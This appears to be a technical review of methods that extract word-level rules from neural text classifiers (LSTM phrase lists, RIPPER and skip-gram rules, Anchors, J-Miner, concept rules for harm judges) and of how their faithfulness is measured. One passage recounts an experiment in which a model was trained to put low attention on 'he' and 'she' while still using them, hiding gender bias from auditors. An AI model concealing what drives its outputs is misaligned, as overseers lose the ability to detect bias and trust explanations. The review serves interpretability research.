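# Are word-level rules faithful explanations of neural text classifiers?

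## What is a word-level rule explanation, and when is it faithful?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or hospital notes by whether the patient has sepsis. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a label through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the coefficients in these operations, often millions of them, until the network labels most of the example texts correctly. In a decision tree, every node is a rule that a person can read. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing networks, points out that it is far less clear what a node or layer of a neural network represents. Researchers have therefore looked for short statements in ordinary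 words that summarise what a classifier does, such as "if a review contains 'waste of time', it is negative". These statements are called word-level rules. They are easy to understand and believe, but it is hard to find out whether they are true of the network.

The network splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used a recurrent network, which processes the text one word at a time. At each word, it combines the word's vector with its hidden state, another vector that carries information about the text so far. In their classifier for Yelp reviews, each word vector had 300 numbers and the hidden state had 512. After the last word, the network multiplies the final hidden state by a row of weights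 for each label to get that label's raw score, or logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, a single logit s is enough, and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1+exp(−s)), which is 0.5 when s is 0 and about 0.95 when s is 3.

Newer classifiers mostly use the transformer, which keeps a hidden state for every token at every layer and uses an operation called attention to combine information from different positions. Developers usually take a general-purpose network already trained on a large body of text and train it further on the specific task, as Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) describe in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*.

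### The forms a rule takes

The simplest rule names a single word. In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) applied a method called Anchors to a recurrent network that classifies sentences from film reviews. Anchors gives a shortlist of words instead of importance scores, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). The ten rules Anchors returned for this network included "if 'good' is present, positive" and the less plausible "if 'the' is present, negative" and "if 'a' is present, positive".

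A phrase rule names several words in a row. Murdoch and Szlam extracted phrases of one to five words, such as "waste of time" and "never catches fire" for negative reviews and "well worth your time" for positive ones. The words in a skip-gram must also appear in the stated order, but other words may come between them. Sushil and colleagues allowed skip-grams of up to four words with at most two skipped, so "no infection" also matches "no signs of infection".

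An absence rule requires that a word or phrase does not occur. Sushil and colleagues give an example from a network they trained on artificial hospital notes. The rule assigns the label "septic" when "infection", "hyperglycemia" and "altered" (from "altered mental status") all have high importance scores and several phrases, such as "no infection", are absent. It covered 17,466 training documents and matched the network's label on every one. However, the importance scores are computed from the network itself, so a reader with only the document could not apply the rule.

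A word-level rule may depend on the absence of a word, which is easy to overlook. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for the internal features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. These features are directions in the model's hidden states that a separate tool picks out. One feature responds to the skip-gram "://" … "com", and anyone who looked at the texts that activate it most would describe it as marking the end of a web address. That description is convincing but incomplete, because the token "twitter", if it appears in the text, draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. The model also has features that follow a counting rule, such as one whose activation tends to be higher when "games" occurs several times.

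Rules can be combined into a rule list, in which the first rule that matches the text decides the label and any later rules are ignored. Murdoch and Szlam built theirs by sorting phrases from strongest to weakest. A weighted word list instead gives each word a number, adds up the numbers of all the words present and chooses the label from the total. A classifier that actually works this way, with one fixed weight per word and no regard for word order, is a bag-of-words model.

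### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "great" the value +2, "good" +1, "dull" −1, "awful" −2 and every other word 0. The word "not" reverses the sign of the next word's value. The logit s is the sum of the values, the probability of "positive" is 1/(1+exp(−s)) as before, and the label is positive when s is above zero and negative when s is below it. Here is how the rule "good means positive" fares on four short texts:

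| Text | s | Probability of "positive" | "Good means positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good script | 1 | 0.73 | holds |
| not good | −1 | 0.27 | fails |
| good cast, awful script | −1 | 0.27 | fails |
| not awful | 2 | 0.88 | does not apply |

The two failures have the same logit but different causes. In "not good", the word "not" reverses the evidence from "good". In "good cast, awful script", "good" still counts as evidence for "positive", but stronger evidence for "negative" outweighs it. Placing the rule "'not good' means negative" at the top of a rule list fixes only the first failure.

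A weighted word list also fails, because no single weight for "not" can handle both "not good" and "not awful". Adding "not" to "good" must lower the total from above the threshold to below it, which requires a negative weight, but adding "not" to "awful" must raise the total, which requires a positive one.

### Rules and scores

Much of the work on explaining classifiers produces attributions instead of rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a split of one prediction into a contribution from each input feature, here each word. Three families of methods recur in the literature. Gradient methods measure how fast the logit changes as the numbers in a word's vector change. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many copies of the text with words removed at random and fits a small weighted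 word list to the classifier's outputs on them, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. A word's Shapley value is the change in output from adding that word, averaged over all the sets of other words it could join. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values and LIME into a common framework.

The toy classifier shows that such a score leaves out how a word's effect depends on the other words. For the text "not good", with a blank in place of any missing word, s is 0 when both words are blank, 0 for "not" alone, 1 for "good" alone, and −1 for both. Adding "good" raises s by 1 when "not" is missing and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, which is 0. Adding "not" changes nothing when "good" is missing and lowers s by 2 when "good" is present, so its Shapley value is −1. The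 two values add up to the logit, as they should. But a reader who sees a zero beside "good" will probably conclude that the word played no part, which is wrong, because replacing it with "awful" raises s from −1 to 2. The score of "not" is −1 in "not good" but +2 in "not awful", and neither score includes the condition that explains the difference.

A word-level rule, such as "'not' followed by 'good' means negative", specifies which texts it covers and what to expect of them. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on Anchors, counts this as a main advantage over LIME, whose weights don't make clear where else they apply. But a rule also has more chances to be wrong, because it makes a claim about every text it covers. An attribution is a local explanation, which covers one prediction. A rule can also be local, but a rule list is usually a global explanation, which covers the classifier's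 behaviour over many texts. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that an explanation that is right about the neighbourhood of one text is not necessarily right about other texts.

Attributions, and any rules built from them, also depend on choices that users seldom see, such as what counts as the absence of a word. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

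### Faithful, plausible, accurate

The field's standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If people were instead asked which words they would go by themselves, and then given their own answer as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely convincing even though it had nothing to do with the network.

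An unfaithful explanation can still be convincing. Lyu and colleagues recount an experiment in which Pruthi and others trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still using those words for its predictions. Anyone who read the attention weights as a list of the words that matter, as many people do, would have concluded that the model was free of gender bias and safe to deploy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

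Accuracy is also different from faithfulness, because it compares the model's labels with the correct ones. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen texts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no bearing on religion. This odd explanation is credible because "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The word is a shortcut, meaning that it correlates with a label in the training data and the model uses it instead of the intended evidence.

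Implausible explanations don't always have such support. Lyu and colleagues discuss a sentiment model whose explanation points to "the" and "a", and note that either the model really relies on those words or the explanation is false. The same two possibilities apply to the Anchors rules for "the" and "a", and the oddness of the rules doesn't show which one is correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would need no explanation. The evaluation should not use correct labels either, since a good method must explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. A model that its designers call interpretable must pass the same tests as any other. They also argue that an explanation can help users perform better without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words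 when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reasoned.

That leaves the question of what to test, since nobody can watch a network reason and compare notes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out without vouching for them:

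- The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. It stands behind the practice of scoring a rule list by its agreement with the network, the share of texts on which both give the same label.
- The prediction assumption holds that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes greatly between two near-identical texts with the same output then comes under suspicion.
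- The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Tests that delete the supposedly important words rely on it.

Each of these assumptions can fail. Lyu and colleagues use sorting algorithms as a counterexample to the model assumption, since they all return the same sorted list but reach it by quite different steps. The toy classifier violates the linearity assumption when "not" appears, because the contribution of "good" then depends on the word next to it. The assumptions are better for detecting false explanations than for confirming true ones. A rule list that gives the wrong labels certainly misdescribes the classifier, but even a list that gives the right labels may be wrong about how the classifier reached them.

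Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They argue that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means a critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose assessing how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Their argument does not always hold for word rules, because a large network may happen to compute a simple function, and a short rule would then reproduce all of its labels. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens. Their practical advice is still sound, since a rule that matches the model on short reviews without negation is useful as long as its users know the limits.

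### Three claims behind one rule

Degrees of faithfulness are of little help until it is clear what the explanation claims about the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, asking for faithfulness in general does not specify what an explanation claims about the model, and each measure specifies it differently. They study attributions and selected words, but the point applies at least as much to rules, because someone who says "good means positive" may mean any of three things.

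The most modest kind of claim is a decision claim, such as that the classifier labels texts containing "good" as positive. If the rule allows no exceptions, a single text that contains "good" but is labelled negative refutes it, and "not good" is such a text. To refute a rule that is claimed to hold 95% of the time, we have to count how often it holds over a suitable sample. Real rules also have counterexamples. The list that Murdoch and Szlam extracted treats "mess" as a sign of a negative review, so it mislabelled a sentence calling a film a "big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", which the network had correctly classed as positive.

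A dependence claim goes further: the label is positive because of the word, in the sense that changing the word would change the output. Suppose that in a collection of reviews "masterpiece" occurs only alongside "great", with nothing negative nearby. The rule "masterpiece means positive" then predicts the toy classifier's label every time it applies. But "masterpiece" has the value 0, so deleting it doesn't change s, which refutes the dependence claim but not the decision claim. Sushil and colleagues probably found a similar case in film reviews. Their rule labels a review negative if "bad", "worst" and "fails" are absent and "feels" weighs heavily, and it matched the network on all 54 training sentences it covered. Hardly anyone would infer that the absence of "worst" pushes the network towards "negative". The conditions are more likely there because the rule-learning program divides up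 the texts word by word.

The logit is a better place to look for such effects than the label. For example, removing "good" from "good, great" lowers s from 3 to 2, so the output depended on the word, but the label stays positive.

The strongest claim is a mechanism claim, that the network internally computes the rule. No collection of inputs and outputs can establish it. Suppose a second classifier has no operation for "not" and instead stores eight entries: the four sentiment words with their usual values, and the phrases "not great" at −2, "not good" at −1, "not dull" at +1 and "not awful" at +2. Wherever a phrase matches, the classifier uses the phrase's value and ignores the word's. Its logit equals the original's on every possible text, yet the rule "'not' reverses the value of the next word" correctly describes only how the original works. Sushil and colleagues raise the same worry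 about rules learned only from a network's outputs, since the rules and the network may reach the same answer in different ways.

Inspecting a network's internals can also mislead. Lyu and colleagues stress that a network does not always use the information it encodes. Language models have been found to encode tense and number even when neither had any bearing on the task's labels. Finding negation encoded in the hidden states would therefore not show that the network reverses anything. Testing that requires changing the internal values and observing the effect on the output. In the toy pair, raising the stored value of "good" from 1 to 3 is enough to distinguish the two classifiers. The original's logit for "not good" drops from −1 to −3, while the twin's stays at −1.

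## How are word rules extracted from a trained classifier?

To extract a rule from a network, a method has to find words that might matter, work out which label they indicate, and combine them into a rule that can label a text by itself. Some methods find those words using only the classifier's outputs, while others also use its gradients or hidden states. In early methods, a condition on a word usually tests whether the word is in the text, but in several later ones it tests something else under the same name.

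### Phrases from a recurrent network

Murdoch and Szlam extracted their phrases from long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a second vector, the cell state c, alongside the hidden state h. At word t it updates them like this, multiplying entry by entry:

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

h(t) = o(t)·tanh c(t)

The new content g(t) and the three gates are computed from the current word and the previous hidden state. Each gate's entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate f controls how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i controls how much new content is added, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state. The logit of a label is w·h(T), where h(T) is the hidden state after the last word, T, and w is that label's row of weights.

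Murdoch and Szlam first split this logit by tracking changes in the cell state. Since c starts at zero, tanh c(T) is the sum of all the changes from one word to the next, and each word can have the change that happened when the network read it:

part of word j = w·[o(T)·(tanh c(j) − tanh c(j−1))]

These parts add up exactly to the logit. Exponentiating them turns the sum into a product, so each word contributes a factor to exp(logit), from which the network computes the label's probability. A factor of 1 means the word made no difference, and a factor above 1 is evidence for the label.

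This split does not account for what happens to a word's content later. For example, suppose the cell state has a single entry and w and the output gate are both 1. The first word raises the cell state to 2. At the second word, the forget gate is 0.1 and nothing new enters, so the cell state falls to 0.2. The split gives the first word a score of tanh 2, or 0.96, and the second word −0.77, even though only a tenth of the first word's content remains. Murdoch and Szlam found that scores of this kind often flagged irrelevant words.

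Their improved split includes the forget gates. Expanding the update rule shows that the final cell state is a sum of contributions, one per word, each scaled down by all the forget gates that came after it:

e(j) = f(j+1)·…·f(T)·i(j)·g(j)

They add up these contributions in reading order and score word j by how much it changes the tanh of the running total. In the example, the first word now gets tanh 0.2, or 0.20, and the second gets 0. The total is the same as before.

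The improved scores are less noisy, but they can miss a word's effect on the forget gate. In the example, the second word scores 0 even though it may have erased the first word's content, since the network computes the forget gate at the second word partly from that word. A word such as "but" or "not" could look irrelevant if it works by closing gates and adds little content of its own. The example also shows that two splits can add up to the same logit while giving the same words different scores, so an exact sum is no evidence that a split is faithful.

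Murdoch and Szlam next score phrases. For each occurrence of a phrase in a collection of texts, they multiply the factors of its words, once for each label. They average the products over all occurrences and divide the average for "positive" by the average for "negative". If the averages are 3 and 0.5, the ratio is 6, and the phrase becomes a rule for "positive" with strength 6. If the ratio is below 1, they invert it and assign the phrase to "negative". There are too many phrases to score them all, so they consider only runs of consecutive words in which every word has a factor above 1.1 for some label.

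The phrases, sorted by strength, form the rule list. A program applies the list to a new text by string matching, without the LSTM, and a person could do the same by hand. These are fully word-level rules, such as "hidden gem" for a positive Yelp review and "worst customer service ever" for a negative one.

The LSTM correctly labelled 95.3% of 38,000 Yelp test reviews, which average 160 words. The rule list from the improved split reached 86.5%, the list from the simple split 81.2%, and a list from gradient scores 65.0%. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, the LSTM reached 87.3%. The lists from the two LSTM-specific splits scored 76.2% and 77.4%, and the gradient list scored 68.0%. Murdoch and Szlam also quote an earlier score of 82.6% for a bag-of-words classifier trained directly on the Treebank. That classifier does not account for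 phrases, but it beat all three lists, probably because it weighs every word in the sentence, whereas a list stops at the first match.

All of these figures measure accuracy against the correct labels, so they only set limits on how often the list and the network agree. On Yelp, the network is wrong on 4.7% of reviews and the best list on 13.5%. With two labels, the list and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. They therefore disagree on between 8.8% and 18.2% of reviews and agree on about 82% to 91%. The same calculation gives 65% to 90% agreement for the better Treebank list.

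Murdoch and Szlam give some of the sentences that the LSTM classified correctly and the list misclassified. "Witty dialogue", a strong phrase for "positive", occurs in a review of an "often-deadly boring" reading of a classic whose witty dialogue is treated carelessly. "Is a great" matches a sentence that calls something a great subject for a movie but complains that Hollywood wasted it. "Happy ending" matches a complaint that the ending is implausible. These phrases are sensible, and each may well have pushed the LSTM towards "positive" in these sentences too, but the list cannot let the rest of the sentence outweigh them.

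The method came closer to the network's accuracy on WikiMovies, a set of questions about films to be answered from the openings of Wikipedia articles. The LSTM answered 80.1% correctly and the best list answered 74.3%, with patterns such as "written by" followed by a name. Encyclopedias state such facts in much the same words each time, so they suit string matching better than reviews do.

### Rules over importance scores

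A list of single phrases can't state a condition like "'infection' is present and 'no infection' is absent". In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) used a standard rule-learning program to find rules that combine conditions. Their classifier was a feedforward network, which takes all its input at once. It sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. Its input was one number per vocabulary word, based on how often the word occurs in the post and how rare it is elsewhere.

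For each post, they computed the gradient of the predicted label's output with respect to each word's number, multiplied it by that number, and kept only the sign. A word has the value 1 if it counts for the predicted label, −1 if it counts against it, and 0 if it is absent. They passed the 1,000 most informative words to RIPPER, a program that builds a rule by adding conditions one at a time and then prunes those that don't help. RIPPER learned a separate set of if-then-else rules for each topic to reproduce the network's predictions.

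Some rules are short, such as "If 'orbit' = 1, space", which covered 29 posts and matched the network on all of them. Others are hard to read. One rule predicts electronics when "used" = 1 and "people", "key", "don", "use", "edu", "medication", "concept" and "did" are all 0, and it matched the network on 36 of the 43 posts it covered. Sushil and colleagues take the absence of "medication" and "key" as a sign that the network rules out medicine and cryptography. The network may do so, but RIPPER adds whatever conditions separate one group of posts from the rest, so it could produce a rule of this form even for a classifier that only adds up weights.

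The rules' reported macro-averaged F-score against the network's predictions was 0.80. The F-score combines precision and recall, and macro-averaging gives every topic equal weight. Precision, the share of the rules' topic assignments that match the network's, was 0.95. Recall, the share of the network's assignments that the rules reproduce, was 0.69, so the rules missed almost a third of them. By topic, the F-score ranged from 0.90 for space, where single words often suffice, to 0.75 for electronics and cryptography.

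The 0.80 is also a best case, because Sushil and colleagues kept the highest-scoring rule set for each topic. RIPPER's results depended heavily on its random seed and settings, with standard deviations of 10 to 18 percentage points depending on the topic. They also learned the rules from the network's predictions on the test posts, so the score doesn't show how well the rules would work on new posts. When they compared the chosen sets with others that scored within one point, only 50% to 79% of the rules matched exactly, varying by topic, although the sets produced the same prediction for 94% to 97% of the posts.

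Sushil and colleagues' later method, published in 2020, works on recurrent networks and produces the skip-gram rules for hospital notes described above. They score each word by multiplying its vector by the gradient of the predicted label's output and adding up the results, and they score each skip-gram by averaging the scores of its words. They keep the 50 highest-scoring skip-grams in each document, and then the 5,000 with the highest totals across the training set. They sort the scores into five levels from strongly negative to strongly positive, with 0 for absence, and a program called PART turns these levels into a rule list. This time they learned the rules from the training documents and tested them on unseen ones.

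On artificial hospital notes, the extracted rules reproduced the labels of four LSTMs with macro F-scores between 98.2% and 99.97%, and two rules were enough to reach the top score for one network. Rules learned only from the presence of skip-grams, without importance scores, reached 75.7% to 84.3%. The gap was wider on real discharge notes, where 16 importance-based rules reached 97.9% and 825 presence-based rules reached 61.7%. When the classifier used only other kinds of notes, which seldom mention sepsis by name, the F-score of the importance-based rules fell to 77.3% and their number grew to 196.

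Sushil and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra information that gradients carry about the network. But some of that information is the predicted label itself, because both of their methods measure each word's importance for the label the network predicted. In the toy classifier, "good" has positive importance in "good, great", where it supports the positive prediction, and negative importance in "good cast, awful script", where it counts against the negative prediction. As long as "not" doesn't occur, "good" has positive importance exactly when the prediction is positive. The rule "if 'good' has positive importance, the label is positive" therefore never fails on such texts, whereas "if 'good' is present, the label is positive" fails on "good cast, awful script".

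Real networks are less regular, but their importance scores can reveal the prediction in the same way. A rule for film reviews labels a sentence negative if a question mark has strongly positive importance, and it matched the network on 81 of 82 training sentences. Positive importance means that the question mark supports whatever the network predicted, so the match shows that when this support is strong, the prediction is nearly always "negative". It doesn't show that sentences with question marks are nearly always negative. The high scores of these rules are therefore not comparable with those of rules that test only whether words are present, and they are weak evidence of how well a reader could predict the network's output from the text.

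Agreement also does not show that the skip-grams were needed. On the artificial notes, single-word rules came within about one percentage point of the skip-gram rules' agreement with the four LSTMs. Sushil and colleagues prefer skip-grams because they are easier to interpret, since "no" on its own does not show what is being negated.

### Anchors: a rule for one text

Anchors needs no gradients or hidden states. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also developed LIME, described it in *Anchors* (2018). It starts from one text and the label that the classifier gives it, and looks for a small set of words in the text that is enough to keep that label. The method generates many variants of the text in which it holds the words of a candidate rule fixed and randomly replaces others. Two quantities decide which rule it returns:

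- Precision is the probability that a variant containing the rule's words gets the same label as the original text.
- Coverage is the probability that a variant generated without holding any words fixed still contains all the words in the rule.

Anchors searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is above a threshold, such as 0.95, with high confidence. It can't try every set of words, since each extra word in the text doubles the number of sets. It therefore starts with an empty rule, tries adding each word in turn, keeps the few most precise candidates and extends those. Precision has to be estimated from samples, so the method makes most of its classifier calls on candidates whose estimated precisions are still too close to rank.

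The toy classifier labels "good cast, awful script" negative. If the variants blank out each free word with probability one half, keeping "awful" makes s −1 or −2, depending on whether "good" stays, so the label is always negative and the precision is 1. Keeping "good" makes s −1 or 1, so the precision is only 0.5. Anchors would therefore return "if 'awful' is present, negative". That rule is false for "not awful", but the precision score doesn't reflect this because no variant of this text contains "not". Precision depends on how the method generates variants, so it only supports claims about texts like those variants.

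*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares Anchors with methods that score words. It reports that the explanations can differ even for simple models, where one would expect them to coincide. The toy classifier gives "great cast, good script" a logit of 3, of which "great" contributes 2 and "good" 1, and these are also the Shapley values. For Anchors, either word is enough, since s stays positive without the other. Both one-word rules have a precision of 1 and the same coverage, so the method may return "good" and leave out "great", which has twice the weight. Both explanations are correct, but an anchor shows which words suffice for the label rather than how much each word contributed. A user who takes an anchor for a list of the important words will misread it.

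Anchors can also explain a classifier globally, if one collects rules for many texts and selects a few that cover the collection well. The ten film-review rules quoted earlier, including "if 'the' is present, negative", were selected this way. Sushil and colleagues measured a macro F-score of 70.3% for these ten rules and 80.2% for their own list of 87, though their own had the advantage of importance scores. A rule that is precise among the variants of one sentence can be useless across a collection, and the rule about "the" looks like an example. Anchors also needed more memory than Sushil and colleagues had available for the long sepsis notes.

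### Words read from hidden states

Many recent text classifiers are language models with further training on one task. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules in the hidden states of such classifiers. Its main results are for classifiers built on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 0.8 billion parameters. A language model predicts the next word by converting its final hidden state into a score for every word in its vocabulary. J-Miner applies this conversion to earlier layers. Since their states are not in the same form as the final one, it first multiplies each by an average Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final layer. The researchers computed this average on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The method ranks vocabulary words for every position in the text at every layer they inspect.

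From there the method has four steps:

1. Take the three top-ranked words at every position of the text in layers 14 to 23, and discard words that name the labels, such as "spam". A word counts as active for the text if it turns up anywhere in what remains.
2. For each word, calculate how often it is active in texts that the classifier puts under one label and how often in the rest. The difference between the two rates is the word's gap.
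3. Keep the 16 words with the largest gaps.
4. Fit a rule to the classifier's own predictions, either a weighted list of the 16 or a logical formula with at most five conditions.

If "click" is active in 80% of the messages that the classifier labels as spam and 10% of the others, its gap is 0.7. When both labels count equally, the best rule that uses only "click" agrees with the classifier ½ + 0.7/2, or 85%, of the time.

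Gao and colleagues compared these rules with weighted lists of 16 words that literally appear in the text, and they selected and fitted these lists in the same way as the rules. They also ran a deletion test. For each text, they took the active word with the largest weight, deleted the parts of the text where J-Miner had detected it, and checked whether the classifier's logits moved in the direction the rule predicts. As a control, they deleted the same number of words at random. The table gives all results in percent.

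| Task | Agreement, 16 internal words | Agreement, 16 literal words | Active words that are in the text | Deletion moves logits as predicted | Same, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 98.3 | 92.3 | 5.8 | 73.8 | 59.2 |
| Sentiment | 84.3 | 62.3 | 4.1 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| Formality | 95.3 | 78.7 | 27.0 | 57.0 | 46.4 |
| IMDB reviews | 89.5 | 69.8 | 6.6 | 51.5 | 39.0 |
| Toxicity | 90.5 | 61.0 | 1.5 | 59.4 | 37.9 |
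| Sarcasm | 75.0 | 66.3 | 13.5 | 68.4 | 61.7 |

On average, the internal words reach 88.8% agreement and the literal words reach 71.7%. A single internal word is enough for 76.7%. The logical formulas do somewhat worse than the weighted lists on every task, and the gap is largest on IMDB, where the formulas reach 83.3%.

It would be misleading to call these rules word-level, because an active word is in the text only 9.8% of the time on average (fourth column). In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the word "amazing" is active because J-Miner reads it at "soooo". When Gao and colleagues refitted the rules using only the cases in which the active word was in the text, agreement fell to 63.3%. Using only the other cases, it was 88.6%, almost the same as with all cases. A rule such as "'worse' counts towards negative" is therefore a claim about a pattern in the hidden states that is labelled "worse".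 Gao and colleagues warn that these labels refer to readings and don't carry their ordinary meanings, and that "not worse" in a formula means only that the method did not read "worse" anywhere.

Someone with only the text can't apply such a rule. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller network to predict the 16 readings from the text and fed its predictions into the unchanged rule. Agreement with the classifier rose to 91.1%, although the small network got all 16 readings right on only 18.4% of texts. When they also trained the small network to imitate the classifier's label probabilities, agreement rose to 93.3%, but its predictions of the readings from the classifier's hidden states became less accurate. This is a good reason not to rely on agreement alone.

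Other results suggest that the rules are less specific to the classifier than one would expect from 88.8% agreement. When Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 words but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's predictions, agreement was 88.7%. The 281 texts that the classifier got wrong are the most informative, because a rule can't match the classifier on them just by being right. The original rules reproduced 66.2% of these mistakes, the refitted ones 63.7%, and the literal words 50.9%. Different sets of variables also seem to summarise the classifier about equally well. On four of the tasks, two other ways of reading the hidden states gave 90.8% and 91.7% agreement, against 89.9% for the Jacobian method.

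The deletion test checks whether the classifier depends on the parts of the text that a rule points to. Targeted deletions did better than random ones on every task, by 12.5 percentage points on average, so the readings locate text that matters to the classifier. In one toxic comment, J-Miner read "hate" at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words moved the difference between the classifier's logits from +7.00 to −6.13 and changed its label, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

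The absolute rates are much less impressive. On IMDB, the logits moved as predicted in barely more than half of the texts. The test also excluded many texts, such as those that would have lost at least half their words, and only 219 of the 600 toxicity texts remained. Even a successful deletion doesn't show that the reading called "hate" was responsible, since removing "dark" and "shameless" also switched off three other readings. Gao and colleagues therefore claim only that the words matter to the classifier, not that the test isolates the effect of a single variable.

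### Concepts in place of words

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain language models that judge whether a request is harmful. The conditions of their rules are concepts, such as "distressing imagery", rather than words. Their method begins with local explanations. For a given request, a second language model proposes concepts as reasons for each possible label. LIME picks out the words that most affected the judge's decision, and a language model then checks whether those words support each concept. Concepts that fail the check are dropped.

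They illustrate this with the request "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which the judge wrongly labels harmful. According to LIME, "cut off" pushes the judge toward the harmful label, while "fish" and "cooking" push it toward harmless. The resulting explanation is that the request is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". The "despite" part is useful because it shows what a correct decision would have taken into account.

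A second algorithm, GloVE, merges many such explanations into a global set of rules. It groups similar concepts, uses a language model to suggest a label for each group, and uses a separate program to check that the original concepts imply the label. The merged concepts keep the links between the original "because" and "despite" concepts. A final rule has the form "harmful if u, despite v or w" and applies when the request contains u and at least one of v and w.

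Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, using seven collections of requests. They compared it with GELPE, an earlier method that finds locally important words and fits a decision tree to them. The table shows agreement with each judge.

| Collection | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
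| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For Granite Guardian, concepts beat words on six collections and tie on BeaverTails. For LlamaGuard, words do slightly or clearly better on five of the seven, although GELPE's F-scores are far lower on some of them, for example 0.08 against 0.66 on XSTest. The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because those collections consist of harmful requests. A rule that always outputs "harmful" would agree with any competent judge on them nearly all the time. XSTest is a better test because it includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and GloVE reaches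 only 0.74 and 0.60 on it. Results also vary between experiments. The same full method scored 0.83 for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod in the main results but 0.74 in a separate comparison.

Concept rules are harder to interpret as descriptions of the judge. The concepts come from a different language model, which may be giving its own reasons for calling a request harmful. The method checks the concepts against words that LIME identifies as important, but a language model again decides whether "cut off" supports "distressing imagery". LIME therefore provides evidence only about the words, and the concept is an interpretation of them. Gajcin and colleagues write that their method verifies that concepts are sufficient to flip the judge's decision, yet no step in the published algorithm adds or removes a concept and queries the judge again.

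To test whether concepts are easier for people to use, the researchers gave 18 colleagues either GloVE's rules or GELPE's and asked them to predict the judge's decisions on ten requests from XSTest. Those with GloVE's rules found them more useful and were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those with GELPE's. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and with two possible answers, neither group did much better than guessing.

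## Is it enough that the rules predict the classifier's decisions?

Researchers mostly judge extracted rules by their agreement with the classifier, the share of texts on which the two give the same label. Many papers call this agreement fidelity, and some call it faithfulness. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained a simple model to imitate a neural network and wrote that the simple model would be "perfectly faithful" if its outputs matched the network's exactly on unseen texts. Identical outputs would confirm a decision claim for texts of that kind, but they are much weaker evidence for a dependence claim or a mechanism claim.

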